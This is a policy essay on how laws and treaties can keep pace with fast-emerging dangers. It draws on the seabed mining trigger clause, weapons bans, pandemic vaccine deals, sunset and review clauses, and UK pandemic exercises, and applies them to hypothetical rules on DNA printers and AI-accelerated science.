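The 1994 agreement also lets a state whose company intends to apply for a mining contract ask the Authority's 36-member Council to finish its mining rules within two years. If the Council misses that deadline and the company applies, the Council "shall nonetheless consider and provisionally approve" the company's plan, using the convention and any provisional rules that exist (quoted in the Earth Negotiations Bulletin).

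Nauru, a small Pacific island state, invoked the clause in June 2021. It sponsored a subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm that was telling investors it expected to start mining in 2024. The two years ran out on 9 July 2023 with no mining rules in place.

On 21 July the Council repeated its view that commercial mining should not take place without rules. It told its secretariat to inform members within three business days if anyone applied, and promised to keep discussing what the clause meant (International Seabed Authority (2023)). In a second decision, it said it intended to adopt the rules in 2025, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2023). Nauru's delegate complained that the compromise was vague and set no firm deadline (Mining Weekly's *Deep-sea mining authority targets 2025 for regulations*). The Metals Company said it would not apply before July 2024, according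 to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2023), and it never applied to the Authority for a mining contract.

The clause forced the Council to hold extra meetings, argue about its own powers and take a public position. The Council could still leave the rules unfinished, because members faced no consequences for missing the deadline. The clause did not produce a mine either. Its wording, "consider and provisionally approve", was ambiguous, and a Council that had to "consider" a plan could argue that it was free to reject one that threatened the marine environment. No company applied, so the Council never had to settle the question.

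The trigger was also a poor one. It depended on a state declaring that a company it sponsored wanted to mine, not on whether scientists understood the seabed well enough to set limits. Once triggered, it set a deadline for writing the law, although the lead time in a trigger formula should cover only the steps that remain once the law exists.

The pressure may also have strengthened the opposition, though concern about deep-sea life would probably have grown even without Nauru's request. By August 2026 more than 45 countries supported a moratorium, according to blue News' *Deep-sea mining* (2026).

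### The United States turns to its own law

In 1980 Congress passed a law that let American companies mine the international seabed. It intended this as an interim measure while the UN talks continued, according to Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026). Because the United States never joined the convention, the law stayed in force. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits under it.

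On 21 January 2026 the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) began letting companies apply for an exploration licence and a mining permit together. The Metals Company's American subsidiary applied the next day for about 65,000 square kilometres. Its sister companies in Nauru and Tonga hold exploration contracts from the Authority for parts of that area.

*The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (Marine Technology News, 2026) reported that NOAA would decide on the application by mid-December. *TMC Provides Third Quarter 2026 Corporate Update* (The Metals Company, 2026) describes that decision as a certification that the company has the money, the skill and a lawful plan. The company expects the permit itself later, before it starts using its collecting equipment at the end of 2027.

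Lawyers disagree about whether this is legal. According to Legal 500, mining outside the Authority arguably breaks customary international law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. A defender of the American position could reply that the United States rejected this regime from the start, and that the Authority has had thirty years to write its rules.

The International Seabed Authority opened an inquiry into whether contractors had broken their obligations, largely because of The Metals Company's two subsidiaries (A&O Shearman, *Deep Sea Mining In 2026*, 2026). The subsidiaries took the Authority to the Seabed Disputes Chamber, the chamber's first such case (EJIL: Talk!, *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind*, 2026).

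The Authority's head, Leticia Carvalho, had thought the mining rules might take several more years. In March 2026 she called for them by the end of the year, partly in reaction to the American push, according to Grist's *Indigenous rights, the environment, and international law*. This competition from outside the treaty did not settle the disputes over sharing profits and paying for environmental damage. The Council postponed the rules again in July (Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal*).

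### Balloons and blinding lasers

States have also banned weapons before armies used them widely. At The Hague in 1899, governments promised not to drop explosives from balloons for five years. William Crozier, an American delegate, proposed the time limit. He argued that balloons of the day could not hit a target accurately and would kill bystanders, but that better ones might shorten wars. Governments could give up a nearly useless weapon because they would be free to reconsider if it improved.

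The promise lapsed in 1905. A second conference renewed it in 1907 until the end of a third conference, which never met. By 1907 airships and aeroplanes were becoming useful, and Germany, France, Russia, Italy and Japan did not sign. The renewed ban applied only in wars where every country fighting had accepted it. In November 1911 an Italian pilot dropped small bombs on Ottoman positions in Libya, and German airships were bombing British towns by 1915. The ban restrained nobody, though it was formally still in force between a few states.

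The 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons has done much better. It bans the use and transfer of lasers designed to blind people permanently. By then several countries had worked on lasers that could do this, and a Chinese manufacturer was offering a portable one for sale, but no army had deployed them widely. None appears to have done so since.

The protocol restricts armies very little. They may still use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs and damage sensors, and accidental blindness from these uses does not violate it. Soldiers could also imagine their own side going blind, and the International Committee of the Red Cross had spent years gathering medical evidence of the injury's effects. Armies had other ways to disable an enemy, so the protocol may have succeeded partly because states hardly wanted the weapon.

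A government negotiating over a weapon that nobody has invented cannot know whether the weapon will turn out more like a bomber or a blinding laser. Its generals will probably ask for a time limit on the agreement, as Crozier did, and the agreement may expire just as the weapon becomes useful.

### Promising vaccines before the pandemic

In 2007 Indonesia refused to share samples of a dangerous bird flu virus, objecting that foreign companies used such samples to make vaccines Indonesians could not afford. The World Health Organization's members settled the dispute in 2011 with the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework.

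Countries send flu viruses with pandemic potential to a network of laboratories. A vaccine manufacturer that wants those viruses signs a contract with the WHO, usually promising at least 10% of the vaccine it makes during the next flu pandemic, some of it free and some at an affordable price. It makes this promise before anyone knows which strain will spread or which company will have the best vaccine. The manufacturer receives the viruses immediately in return, so the promise does not depend on goodwill alone.

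No flu pandemic has tested the contracts since. In an emergency, a government could prevent a willing manufacturer from delivering by banning vaccine exports. India restricted exports of Covid vaccines in 2021. The contracts also cover only physical material, and companies can now design some vaccines from a published genetic sequence without receiving a sample.

The Pandemic Agreement, which WHO members adopted in May 2025, would extend the exchange to other diseases. Countries would share samples and sequences, and manufacturers would promise vaccines, tests and treatments. But the details were left to an annex, and no country can sign or ratify the agreement until negotiators finish that annex, according to Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026). They missed their May 2026 target. In November they set a new target of May 2027 (WHO, *Member States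 reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

One difficulty is deciding which pathogens the annex covers. The September draft included any pathogen that could spread steadily between people and cause a pandemic emergency, which would include undiscovered diseases. Ramakrishnan (2026), who writes for an advocacy network, reports in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* that negotiators were still discussing whether to add a list of examples and whether to leave out flu. Delegates also told Ramakrishnan that they saw no reason to rush. That may be sensible given the stakes, but countries had no such agreement to rely on during the Ebola epidemic of the same year.

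### Tightening a treaty without a new one

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 controls chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Governments signed it before scientists had established what was causing the ozone hole over Antarctica. It first required industrialised countries to halve their use of CFCs, gases found in refrigerators and spray cans, by the end of the century. In 1990 the parties changed this to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline forward to 1996.

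They could act so quickly because the protocol separates two kinds of change:

- An **adjustment** makes the limits on a listed chemical stricter. If the parties cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds vote is enough, provided it includes a majority of developing countries and a majority of the others. The change binds every party six months after the UN notifies them, and no parliament has to ratify it.
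- An **amendment** adds a new chemical. It binds only the states that ratify it. The parties agreed in 2016 to control HFCs, the gases that had replaced many of the older ones, and that amendment took effect in 2019.

Under the Montreal Protocol, expert panels review the science, the effects and the available substitutes at least every four years, so the parties have fresh evidence when they consider an adjustment. The parties have agreed on every adjustment by consensus so far, though the possibility of a vote probably makes it harder for one country to hold out. Companies had also found substitutes for CFCs, which made a faster timetable affordable. The protocol restricts trade in the controlled chemicals with states that do not join, which gives those states a reason to join.

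A procedure like the Montreal Protocol's would let the Seabed Authority's members tighten environmental limits after agreeing on a first set of rules, but they have not yet done so. It would also do little about an unfamiliar danger, because the Protocol's members can tighten existing controls quickly but take longer to add new ones. Rules meant to cover technologies they don't yet name need a quick procedure for additions too. The Chemical Weapons Convention comes closer, since its members can add chemicals to its lists by a simplified procedure, but adding the Novichok nerve agents still took about 20 months, from the first proposal in October 2018 until the change took effect in June 2020.

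### A treaty on a technology with no name

The table sets out a possible design for a treaty among a group of states on any future technology that would let a few people kill on a vast scale.

| Part of the treaty | Possible wording | Reason for the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets off the trigger | Any member may request a study, and an independent scientific panel decides whether the condition holds | Nauru could start the seabed clock on behalf of a company it sponsored |
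| What follows | Members suspend exports of the equipment the panel names for six months | A duty to "consider" left the Seabed Authority free to do nothing |
| How controls change | Members can tighten limits and add equipment by a two-thirds vote | Waiting for every parliament to ratify would take years |
| What members get at once | Access to the panel's findings and to shared vaccines or detectors | Flu vaccine makers signed contracts because they needed the samples |
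| What leaving costs | One year's notice, and loss of trade in the listed equipment | A state that expects to win has a growing reason to leave |

The notice period matters more when research speeds up. States can leave the Biological Weapons Convention or the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on three months' notice, while the Montreal Protocol requires a year. If a country needed eight months to turn a discovery into a weapon, and began on the day it gave notice, the last five months of work would be legal under a three-month notice period. Under a one-year period, all of the work would break the treaty, and the other members would have time to respond. A notice period doesn't deal with states that cheat or never join, so this treaty would also need inspections.

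Governments might be more willing to sign a treaty that covers many technologies at once, because each could expect to gain from some inventions and suffer from others. AI weakens this incentive. If AI systems do most of the research, the countries with the best AI may lead in almost every field, and they probably already know who they are, so their p in the earlier formula is high from the start. A treaty would then have to offer them a large share of the benefits, or protection from dangers that their lead does not remove, such as a pathogen that infects the people who made it.

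That suggests starting with weapons that could also harm whoever uses them, and with duties that place little burden on the leading states. States could agree now to report a dangerous discovery to one another within days and to let the panel examine it in confidence, and leave export bans to a later vote. Governments would want to hear quickly about a virus that spreads across borders, whether or not they expect to lead in biology.

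## Setting expiry dates and reviews that take place

The Montreal Protocol is a treaty that requires regular scientific reviews. A national legislature can likewise schedule a law's next review with either a sunset clause or a review clause. If lawmakers do nothing, a law with a sunset clause expires on its set date, while a law with a review clause stays in force unchanged.

### What happens when lawmakers are busy

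A sunset clause can end a rule that people still need, while a review clause can keep one that has lost its purpose. Outdated rules can last a long time, as in metal casting. Regulators once made manufacturers add extra metal to cast parts because nobody was sure how strong a casting would be. IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2016) records Granger Morgan of Carnegie Mellon University telling a London conference that the requirement remains even though engineers now understand casting well. He feared that regulators would make the same mistake with 3D-printed metal.

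Let w be the probability that a rule is still worth having when its date arrives, H the loss if a useful rule lapses, and K the loss if a useless one stays. When lawmakers do nothing, a sunset clause costs wH on average and a review clause costs (1 − w)K. The sunset clause is the safer choice when:

(1 − w)K > wH

Suppose a licensing requirement for DNA printers is 80% likely to be needed in five years. Letting a needed requirement lapse would cost $500 million, and keeping an unneeded one would cost $100 million. If the legislature does nothing, a sunset clause ends the requirement, at an average cost of $400 million, while a review clause keeps it, at an average cost of $20 million. The legislature should therefore choose the review clause. The same reasoning could easily favour a sunset clause for a power to search homes without a warrant, and it explains why emergency orders expire.

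The sum leaves out the main argument for sunset clauses, that the threat of expiry makes lawmakers act. Two American laws have tested that argument since 2023.

### Two American laws that expired

The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards were the kind of control on ingredients a government would want if somebody published a recipe for a new poison. Plants that held more than a set amount of certain chemicals had to report them to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. High-risk plants also had to carry out a security plan that met 18 standards, such as those for fencing and staff checks.

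In July 2023 the House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to extend the programme for two years. A motion to take up the bill failed in the Senate on 26 July, the Senate left for its recess, and the programme's authority ended on 28 July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023). Senator Rand Paul had argued in a speech that the programme burdened business and duplicated other agencies' work. He had some grounds for the claim of duplication, since the GAO had found overlapping requirements in six of the eight other federal programmes it examined. The GAO had also found gaps, because the law exempted some plants.

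A review could have removed the overlap and kept the rest. The expiry ended the duties of about 3,300 high-risk facilities, although the industry's trade associations had asked for renewal, according to Bulk Transporter's *Congress allows Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards to expire*. CISA can no longer inspect plants or make them report their chemicals, according to its notice *Actions to Improve Chemical Facility Safety and Security*. Employers also can no longer have the agency check staff against the federal terrorist watchlist. Fences stay up after a lapse, but owners may stop paying for guards.

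Jen Easterly, then the agency's director, said in an interview that the danger grew with every day without renewal (Bloomberg Law, *Terrorist Vetting, Chemical Oversight Skipped Under Rule Gap*, 2023). She was defending her own programme, and the harm is hard to measure because attacks on chemical plants are rare with or without the rules.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits when they share evidence of hacking with one another or with the government. Congress set it to expire after ten years, and it lapsed on 30 September 2025. Companies lost an antitrust exemption, explicit permission to monitor networks despite wiretapping laws, and confidentiality for what they told officials, according to Mondaq's *Expiration Of Critical Cyber Information Sharing Law Creates Confusion About Authorities*.

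Congress then revived the law until 30 January 2026, when it briefly lapsed again. On 3 February President Trump signed an extension to 30 September, which Congress had backdated to the original expiry (Wiley Rein, *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, 2026). The backdating protects a company that shared data in October 2025, but its lawyers could not have counted on that at the time. A stopgap budget law later moved the expiry date to 11 December 2026.

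The February extension changed only the law's expiry date, according to Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026* (2026), so expiry did not make lawmakers reconsider the law's contents. Meanwhile, AI had changed what companies needed to share. The House passed a defence bill that would extend the law to 2035 and add definitions for AI, but the Senate had not begun debating its own version by November, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026).

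Rand Paul, who by then chaired the responsible Senate committee, would not allow a long renewal without an amendment to stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). A sunset clause therefore gives anyone who can block a vote bargaining power, which they may use to demand something the law barely touches. With a review clause instead, Paul could still have blocked a revision, but companies would have kept their protections.

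The damage so far seems modest. Michael Daniel, who leads an alliance of companies that share such data, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change", though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged newcomers. Companies that already share data can continue out of habit for a while, but they are less likely to keep performing an expensive duty that way. A lapse can also damage programmes that lawmakers built on the expired law. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reported warnings from trade associations that a new Treasury clearinghouse for fixing software flaws depends on these protections.

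A legislature can pair a sunset clause with a period in which operations continue after the law expires. Section 702, which allowed the US government to intercept foreigners' communications without a warrant, expired in June 2026, but operations can continue until March 2027, according to Common Dreams' *Coalition Says Don't Renew Spying Power in NDAA*. That gives Congress about nine months to resolve its disagreement before operations have to stop.

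### Thirty-two attempts at review

A review clause avoids these lapses, but somebody still has to carry out the review. In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) searched for American examples of planned adaptation, in which an agency promises a review and also looks for new evidence. NIH did this when it loosened its recombinant DNA guidelines.

The researchers found 32 reported initiatives, mostly in health, safety and the environment. They first kept only those that officials had actually carried out and that dealt with the substance of rules, which excluded over half. Six of those excluded were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers could not confirm that any of them had led to a review.

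Some of the remaining agencies had changed rules without gathering evidence, and others had gathered evidence without changing rules. The highway safety agency, for example, published studies on how its rules had worked, but staff knew of no case in which it had used the studies to adjust a rule. Only five programmes did both, covering air pollution, aviation safety, drug safety, and nutrition standards for people and for animals.

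The number depends on how strictly one applies the definition. *Lessons of the Past*, a set of conference slides (Oye, 2016), counts only four successes among the same 32, leaving out aviation and drugs and adding a review of radiation standards. Neither count gives a general success rate, because the researchers collected initiatives that somebody had written about or remembered. A missing record also doesn't prove that no review took place. Still, four American presidents in a row ordered some general review of existing rules, and only the first President Bush's effort left a public account of its results. One of his advisers had difficulty identifying specific changes that came from it.

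Agencies have understandable reasons to avoid reviews. Their budgets barely cover new rules, and a regulator that reverses itself can look weak or arbitrary. Companies that have already paid to comply often prefer a poor rule to a changing one, and IRGC reports that companies also worry that revision will only make rules stricter. McCray and colleagues found that planned adaptation, where it existed, usually resulted from pressure outside the agency.

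### The air-quality reviews

The strongest of the five programmes began as a last-minute addition to a 1977 law. Congress required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to re-examine its health standards for common air pollutants every five years, starting in 1980. Each review has several steps:

1. Staff in the agency's research office summarise all the available science on a pollutant's effects.
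2. An independent committee of scientists checks that the summary is sound and up to date.
3. Policy officials consider whether the evidence justifies a different standard.
4. The head of the agency decides.

The scientists who judge the evidence work somewhat independently of the office that runs the pollution programme, so officials with a policy to defend have less influence over the findings.

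The EPA fell behind the five-year schedule, and several reviews began only after opponents sued and courts ordered the agency to proceed. It still completed reviews for all six pollutants. Some standards became stricter and others looser, and by 2009 the agency had changed the particle standard three times, about once a decade.

Those changes redefined which particles were the problem. The first standard limited all airborne particles, because people worried about visible black smoke. Studies then showed that smaller particles were more closely linked to illness and death, so the agency switched to particles under 10 micrometres across, and later added a limit for those under 2.5. One of the studies, described by Oye, followed more than 8,000 people in six cities and adjusted for smoking, occupation and weight.

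Congress funded much more particle research than the EPA had requested, and the National Academies helped plan ten years of it around the coming reviews. Without a scheduled review, researchers and their funders would have had less reason to study a question that officials regarded as closed. The reviews mattered because, by the estimates that McCray and colleagues cite, clean-air rules produced about three-quarters of the measured benefits of all federal regulation, and controlling particles produced 90% of that.

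Nobody can say how quickly the standard would have changed without the reviews. Trans fats offer a rough comparison. American regulators accepted these artificially hardened fats as safe in the 1970s and moved to label and then ban them between 2003 and 2013, long after researchers had linked them to heart disease. Oye estimates that the delay caused 7,000 to 30,000 extra deaths a year. But he also lists a late response under the air programme. Scientists recognised the danger of fine particles in the early 1990s, and over a decade later the agency was only beginning to make the deep cuts in sulphur emissions that would reduce the particles.

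### Review dates in European digital law

European legislators now put review dates in almost every digital law. Schrepel scored eight such laws adopted between 2022 and 2024 against fourteen criteria, as he summarises in *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation*. Nearly all require an evaluation, typically every three to five years. The AI Act requires a yearly check of its lists of banned practices and high-risk uses, and a review of most of the rest every four years.

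The laws are weaker on what should follow. Only the AI Act and the Chips Act, which supports semiconductor manufacturing, define in advance the measures for judging success. Only the European Commission can propose a revision, and Schrepel found almost no institution with the job of turning experience into proposals. The AI Act is an exception, since its board of national representatives may recommend amendments.

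The criticism of the Commission is partly unfair to these laws, because the EU's treaties give the Commission a near-monopoly on proposing legislation of any kind. A law could still let others force the Commission to open a review. Schrepel suggests giving that right to a group of member states that together have at least 35% of the EU's population.

His survey covers what the laws require. It cannot show whether the reviews will happen, because most are not yet due. The six American promises that left no record are a reason to doubt that they will.

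### How often to review

If an indicator doubles every four months, it doubles twelve times between reviews four years apart and grows about 4,000-fold. With yearly reviews it doubles three times and grows eightfold. Revising the rule takes time as well. Let R be the interval between reviews, L the time needed to turn a finding into a working rule, and D the doubling time. Just before a revised rule takes effect, the indicator has grown since the previous review by a factor of:

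2^((R + L)/D)

The table uses a doubling time of four months and assumes that a revision takes a year.

| Time between reviews | Growth between reviews | Growth before the revised rule takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Five years | 33,000-fold | 260,000-fold |
| Four years | 4,100-fold | 33,000-fold |
| One year | 8-fold | 64-fold |
| Three months | 1.7-fold | 13-fold |

Even quarterly reviews leave the rule 13-fold out of date, because eightfold growth occurs during the year of revision alone. A legislature that already has yearly reviews gains more by speeding up revision, for example by letting officials change a threshold within weeks, than by ordering more frequent reviews.

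These figures extrapolate from the length of software tasks that AI can complete, which has recently doubled roughly every four months. That trend may slow or stop, and nobody has shown that toxic compounds or DNA printers multiply at the same rate. A 4,000-fold rise in an indicator also need not mean 4,000 times the danger. If an indicator doubles every two years, it grows only fourfold between reviews four years apart, and the AI Act's longer cycle would look reasonable.

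### Reviews after an accident

In aviation, accidents and near misses prompt safety reviews, so the reviews don't depend on scheduled dates. The National Transportation Safety Board keeps teams ready to investigate civil air accidents, and it also studies near misses. It has no power over aircraft licences and can only recommend changes, but authorities had adopted over 80% of its more than 10,000 recommendations by the time McCray and colleagues wrote. Congress made the board fully independent in 1975, after cargo doors failed in flight on some DC-10 airliners and critics accused the manufacturer, the regulator and the White House of resisting the board's advice.

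An accident starts an investigation within hours, while a five-year review could come years too late. But fine particles usually don't cause such an event, because at ordinary levels they shorten many lives by a little. The London smog of December 1952, which killed thousands of people and led to a government inquiry, was a rare exception. Event-driven reviews also miss changes that nobody listed as triggers. In 2012 the United States set fuel-economy targets up to 2025 and scheduled a review for 2017. Oil then became much cheaper than officials had expected, which weakened the economic case for the targets. The scheduled review would prompt officials to reconsider them even though there had been no accident.

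Toxic industrial materials resemble particles, so laws on them need reviews on fixed dates. A self-assembling drone or an engineered germ may change the situation in a week, so laws on those also need reviews triggered by events. The simplest legal wording requires a review every year or within 30 days of a listed event, whichever comes first. For an unfamiliar danger, the list should include near misses, such as a failed attempt to make a virus at home, because the first success could be a catastrophe.

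### Making the review happen

The programmes that worked suggest four provisions for a law such as the one on DNA printers:

- **A named body.** An independent panel should judge the evidence, and the licensing office should decide what to change. All five of the successful programmes separated these jobs in some way.
- **Funded research.** The law should pay for tests of new printers between reviews. Experts used to update American nutrition standards about every five years, but after their core funding ended in 1995 they could do so only when several sponsors shared the cost.
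- **A legal deadline.** As with triggers, the law should set a date by which the office has to act, and it should require reasons if the office changes nothing.
- **Standing to sue.** Manufacturers and public-health groups should both be able to ask a court to enforce the deadline.

The evidence that a right to sue helps comes mainly from the air-quality programme, where lawsuits started reviews that the agency had neglected. A court can order an agency to decide, but it can't supply the missing research, so the right does little without research funding.

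McCray and colleagues were puzzled that neither companies nor campaigners press for reviews, since each side usually thinks some existing rules are wrong. A legislature could give them a reason to by attaching a modest consequence to a missed deadline. If the panel's report on DNA printers were late, the number that each manufacturer may sell could fall by a tenth every month until the report appeared. The licence would stay in force, unlike a law that reaches its expiry date, and manufacturers would have a strong reason to want the report on time. They would also want it to be favourable, so the law should not let them choose the panel.

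## Rehearsing the plan and keeping it usable

A review keeps a law up to date, but in an emergency officials also have to find the law, understand it and carry it out with whatever staff and equipment they have. A rehearsal can show them in advance whether they can do this. Britain rehearsed for a pandemic in 2016, about three years before Covid. A public inquiry has since questioned the ministers and officials involved, so we have an unusually full record of what they prepared and what they did about its faults.

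### The flu strategy of 2011

The Department of Health's *UK Influenza Pandemic Preparedness Strategy 2011* (2011) followed a review of the country's response to swine flu. Ministers presented it in the UK government's *UK one of best prepared for pandemic* (2011) as a way to keep Britain among the best-prepared countries in the world.

In the planners' reasonable worst case, half the population would fall ill and 2.5% of the sick would die, which comes to 837,500 deaths among 67 million people. They argued that local and central planners needed one set of assumptions to avoid confusion. That is a good reason to write assumptions down, although any mistake in them would then affect everyone's plans.

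The planners' most important assumption was that a new virus would almost certainly be impossible to contain, either abroad or on arrival in Britain, and that local restrictions could not buy time. They therefore planned to treat the sick, cope with the deaths and encourage healthy people to live as normally as possible. Heather Hallett, the retired judge who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, found in *Module 1* (2024) that Britain had prepared to manage deaths on this scale, with little thought of preventing them.

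The government's risk assessments had a similar gap. In 2019 officials expected up to 820,000 deaths from a flu pandemic but only about 200 from any other new infectious disease, basing the second figure on the SARS outbreak of 2002 to 2003. Covid killed more than 200,000 people in Britain. Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's civil emergencies office, told the Inquiry that her staff lacked the capacity to plan for several kinds of pandemic.

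### Exercise Cygnus

Over three days in October 2016, more than 950 people acted out a severe flu pandemic. They came from 13 government departments, the health service, local public services and several prisons, according to the UK government's *Annex A* (2020). The official report on the exercise, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) later released, concluded that Britain's command structures were sound but that its plans, policies and capability were not sufficient for a severe pandemic.

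The report listed 22 detailed lessons. Hospitals and social care could not expand fast enough, and the NHS's plan to move patients out of hospital would put heavy demands on social care. Many participants relied on their memories of swine flu instead of opening the plans, and the report recommended keeping plans and guidance in one central place.

In February 2017 ministers agreed on three further pieces of work. Officials would consider whether people without essential jobs should stay at home, plan for pandemics with different characteristics, and look at more radical ways to control transmission. The Pandemic Flu Readiness Board, which the government set up the next month, left all three out of its work plan. The ministers' committee never met again. The board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019, while the government was preparing to leave the European Union without a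 deal.

A progress table from June 2020 shows 14 of the 22 lessons still incomplete. That October, the government told Parliament that it had accepted all 22 and acted on each, according to Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 20th October 2020* (2020). Both can be true, because a department can act on a lesson for years without finishing it.

People who needed the results often did not get them. Only eight of the 42 local resilience forums, the groups of councils and emergency services that plan for disasters, took part. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, got the report in 2020 only because another organisation had gone to court. It did not hear about Exercise Alice, a 2016 exercise on the coronavirus MERS, until 2022. Its chief executive told the Inquiry that councils would have planned differently had they known quarantine might matter.

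### What the preparation supplied

The readiness board did finish one important job, a draft emergency bill for a flu pandemic. In early 2020 government lawyers adapted it into the Coronavirus Act, which ministers introduced on 19 March and which became law six days later. Among other things, the Act let regulators quickly register former nurses and gave officials powers over the storage of bodies. These provisions dealt with staff shortages and large numbers of deaths, two problems Cygnus had exposed.

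It is hard to say how many weeks the draft saved. Parliament would probably have passed an emergency law quickly anyway, but the lawyers would have been writing it while advising on everything else. The draft also contributed less to the response than its quick passage suggests, because ministers used the older public health law to impose England's first lockdown, the measure that most changed people's lives.

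Preparing to leave the EU helped too, although it had delayed the pandemic work. Oliver Dowden, a former Cabinet Office minister, told the Inquiry that it had made the country "match fit", because the government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff whom it could move to the pandemic response. Officials had also learned more about supply chains and built up stocks of critical medicines. Dowden was defending his own government's choices, but staff and medicines are useful in many emergencies, and a finished flu plan would have helped less against Covid.

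### What it lacked

Before 2020, nobody in Britain had rehearsed mass testing, mass contact tracing or a lockdown. Public Health England, the agency responsible for infectious diseases, expected to test and trace a few hundred people. The Department of Health had suspended a study of quarantine methods in East Asia to save staff time. The Treasury had no plan for supporting an economy in which people stayed at home for months. George Osborne, a former chancellor, said that as far as he knew no Western treasury had one.

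Britain's government largely abandoned its 2011 strategy when Covid arrived, and officials had to devise new policies while infections were growing. South Korea could contain far more cases, which the top official at Britain's health department called the key difference between the two countries.

*UK Government ‘failed citizens’ with lack of preparation for COVID-19 pandemic* (Ireland, 2024) reports that Hallett, on publishing her report, said Britain had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". Matt Hancock, the health secretary in 2020, told the Inquiry that planning to deal with a pandemic's effects instead of preventing it was a bigger error than choosing the wrong virus. He had a reason to blame the strategy, since he had been responsible for it for 18 months before Covid. But Cygnus partly supports his view, because it showed that Britain was unready even for flu.

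The two errors were probably connected. Flu usually passes from one person to the next in about three days, faster than the early strains of Covid, so there is less time to trace contacts. The planners therefore had more reason to be pessimistic about containing flu than Covid. Their assumption was in the published strategy, so anyone could have asked in January 2020 whether it held for the new virus. Officials would have been better able to answer if they had already rehearsed with a disease that spread more slowly than flu.

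### A bank rescue plan behind glass

In 2008, the US Treasury prepared for a banking collapse with a much shorter document. That February, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson asked his staff to explore options with the Federal Reserve, the central bank, according to a draft history from the think tank Brookings (2018). His advisers Phillip Swagel and Neel Kashkari wrote a memo called "Break the Glass", after fire alarms used only in an emergency. In April, Paulson took them to present it to Ben Bernanke, the Federal Reserve's chairman, according to Bank Director's *Break the Glass*.

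The memo's main proposal was for the Treasury to buy $500 billion of mortgage-related assets from banks. The memo also discussed insuring those assets, refinancing homeowners' loans and buying shares in banks. Paulson needed authority and money from Congress to do any of this.

After the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September, the Treasury asked Congress for $700 billion to buy assets that banks could not easily sell, as Swagel (2009) recounts. The House of Representatives rejected a first bill, but Congress passed a revised one on 3 October. The law also let the Treasury buy securities that banks issued. Baily and Litan (2008) argued that this might restore confidence more effectively than buying troubled assets, because it would strengthen weak banks directly. The Treasury soon switched to this approach and put capital into nearly 700 lenders, according to another Brookings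 (2018) draft.

The memo's main proposal therefore shaped the request to Congress, while one of its alternatives became the policy. The memo's brevity probably helped, because it offered choices with few instructions and officials could change their minds without discarding the plan. Its writers still worked at the Treasury five months later, so nobody had to rediscover the memo. Britain's strategy was far more detailed but included no developed alternative for a government that wanted to stop the virus.

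The Treasury might have decided to put capital into banks without the memo, since Britain announced its own plan to do so on 8 October 2008. Brevity also had a drawback. The first bill that the Treasury sent to Congress ran to about three pages and would have barred courts from reviewing the secretary's decisions, so Congress had to negotiate oversight in the middle of a panic. Officials could have drafted the oversight provisions in April, when they had time.

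### Rehearsing something unexpected

Britain's latest pandemic exercise took more account of uncertainty. Exercise Pegasus, held on three days in September and October 2025, used an imaginary new enterovirus, according to Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 4th November 2025* (2025). Participants practised containing the virus, a step Cygnus had left out. The government also planned a fourth phase, on recovery, for 2026.

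Exercise Pegasus could not fully test the UK's new pandemic plan because officials were still writing it while they prepared for the exercise. Marsh described this work to the NHS England board in *Pandemic preparedness & Exercise Pegasus*. The UK government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy* (2026) replaced the flu strategy, which was more than 14 years old, in March. It covers improvements up to 2030, but the government states that it is not a response plan and does not set out who would do what in a pandemic. Ministers also promised a draft "All Pandemic Hazards Bill" to cover a wider range of diseases (Pharmacy Business, *£1 billion invested in health protection as new Pandemic Strategy published*).

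The government promised the full Pegasus report for winter 2026, about a year or more after the third exercise day. The Inquiry had recommended publishing findings within three months of an exercise, followed by an action plan, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*. Officials need the lessons about containment first, although the government could reply that the exercise does not end until the recovery phase.

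Governments have also begun to rehearse for failures of AI. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency held two discussion exercises on AI security incidents in 2024, and in January 2025 it published a guide to sharing information about them. The guide covers attacks on AI systems and flaws in them, so it would help little against a poison or germ designed with AI.

An exercise for AI-accelerated science should probably include two unrelated emergencies at once, such as an engineered virus and a toxic building material. Hallett found that Britain's system relied on stopping preparation for one emergency to work on another. An exercise with only one emergency would hide that weakness, because every participant could concentrate on the same problem.

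### A checklist for a plan

The table applies five questions to Britain's flu strategy as it stood in January 2020 and to a plan for enforcing the hypothetical law on DNA printers.

| Question | Flu strategy, January 2020 | Plan for the DNA printer law |
|---|---|---|
| Do the planners state their assumptions? | Yes, but nobody had seriously re-examined them | State that a few manufacturers sell all the printers and that officials can find them |
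| Have officials rehearsed with a hazard the plan did not expect? | No; Cygnus used flu | Rehearse with free designs that people build at home |
| Does somebody track each recommendation until it is complete? | Only in part; most of Cygnus's lessons were unfinished | Publish the list, and let an outsider confirm that each change works |
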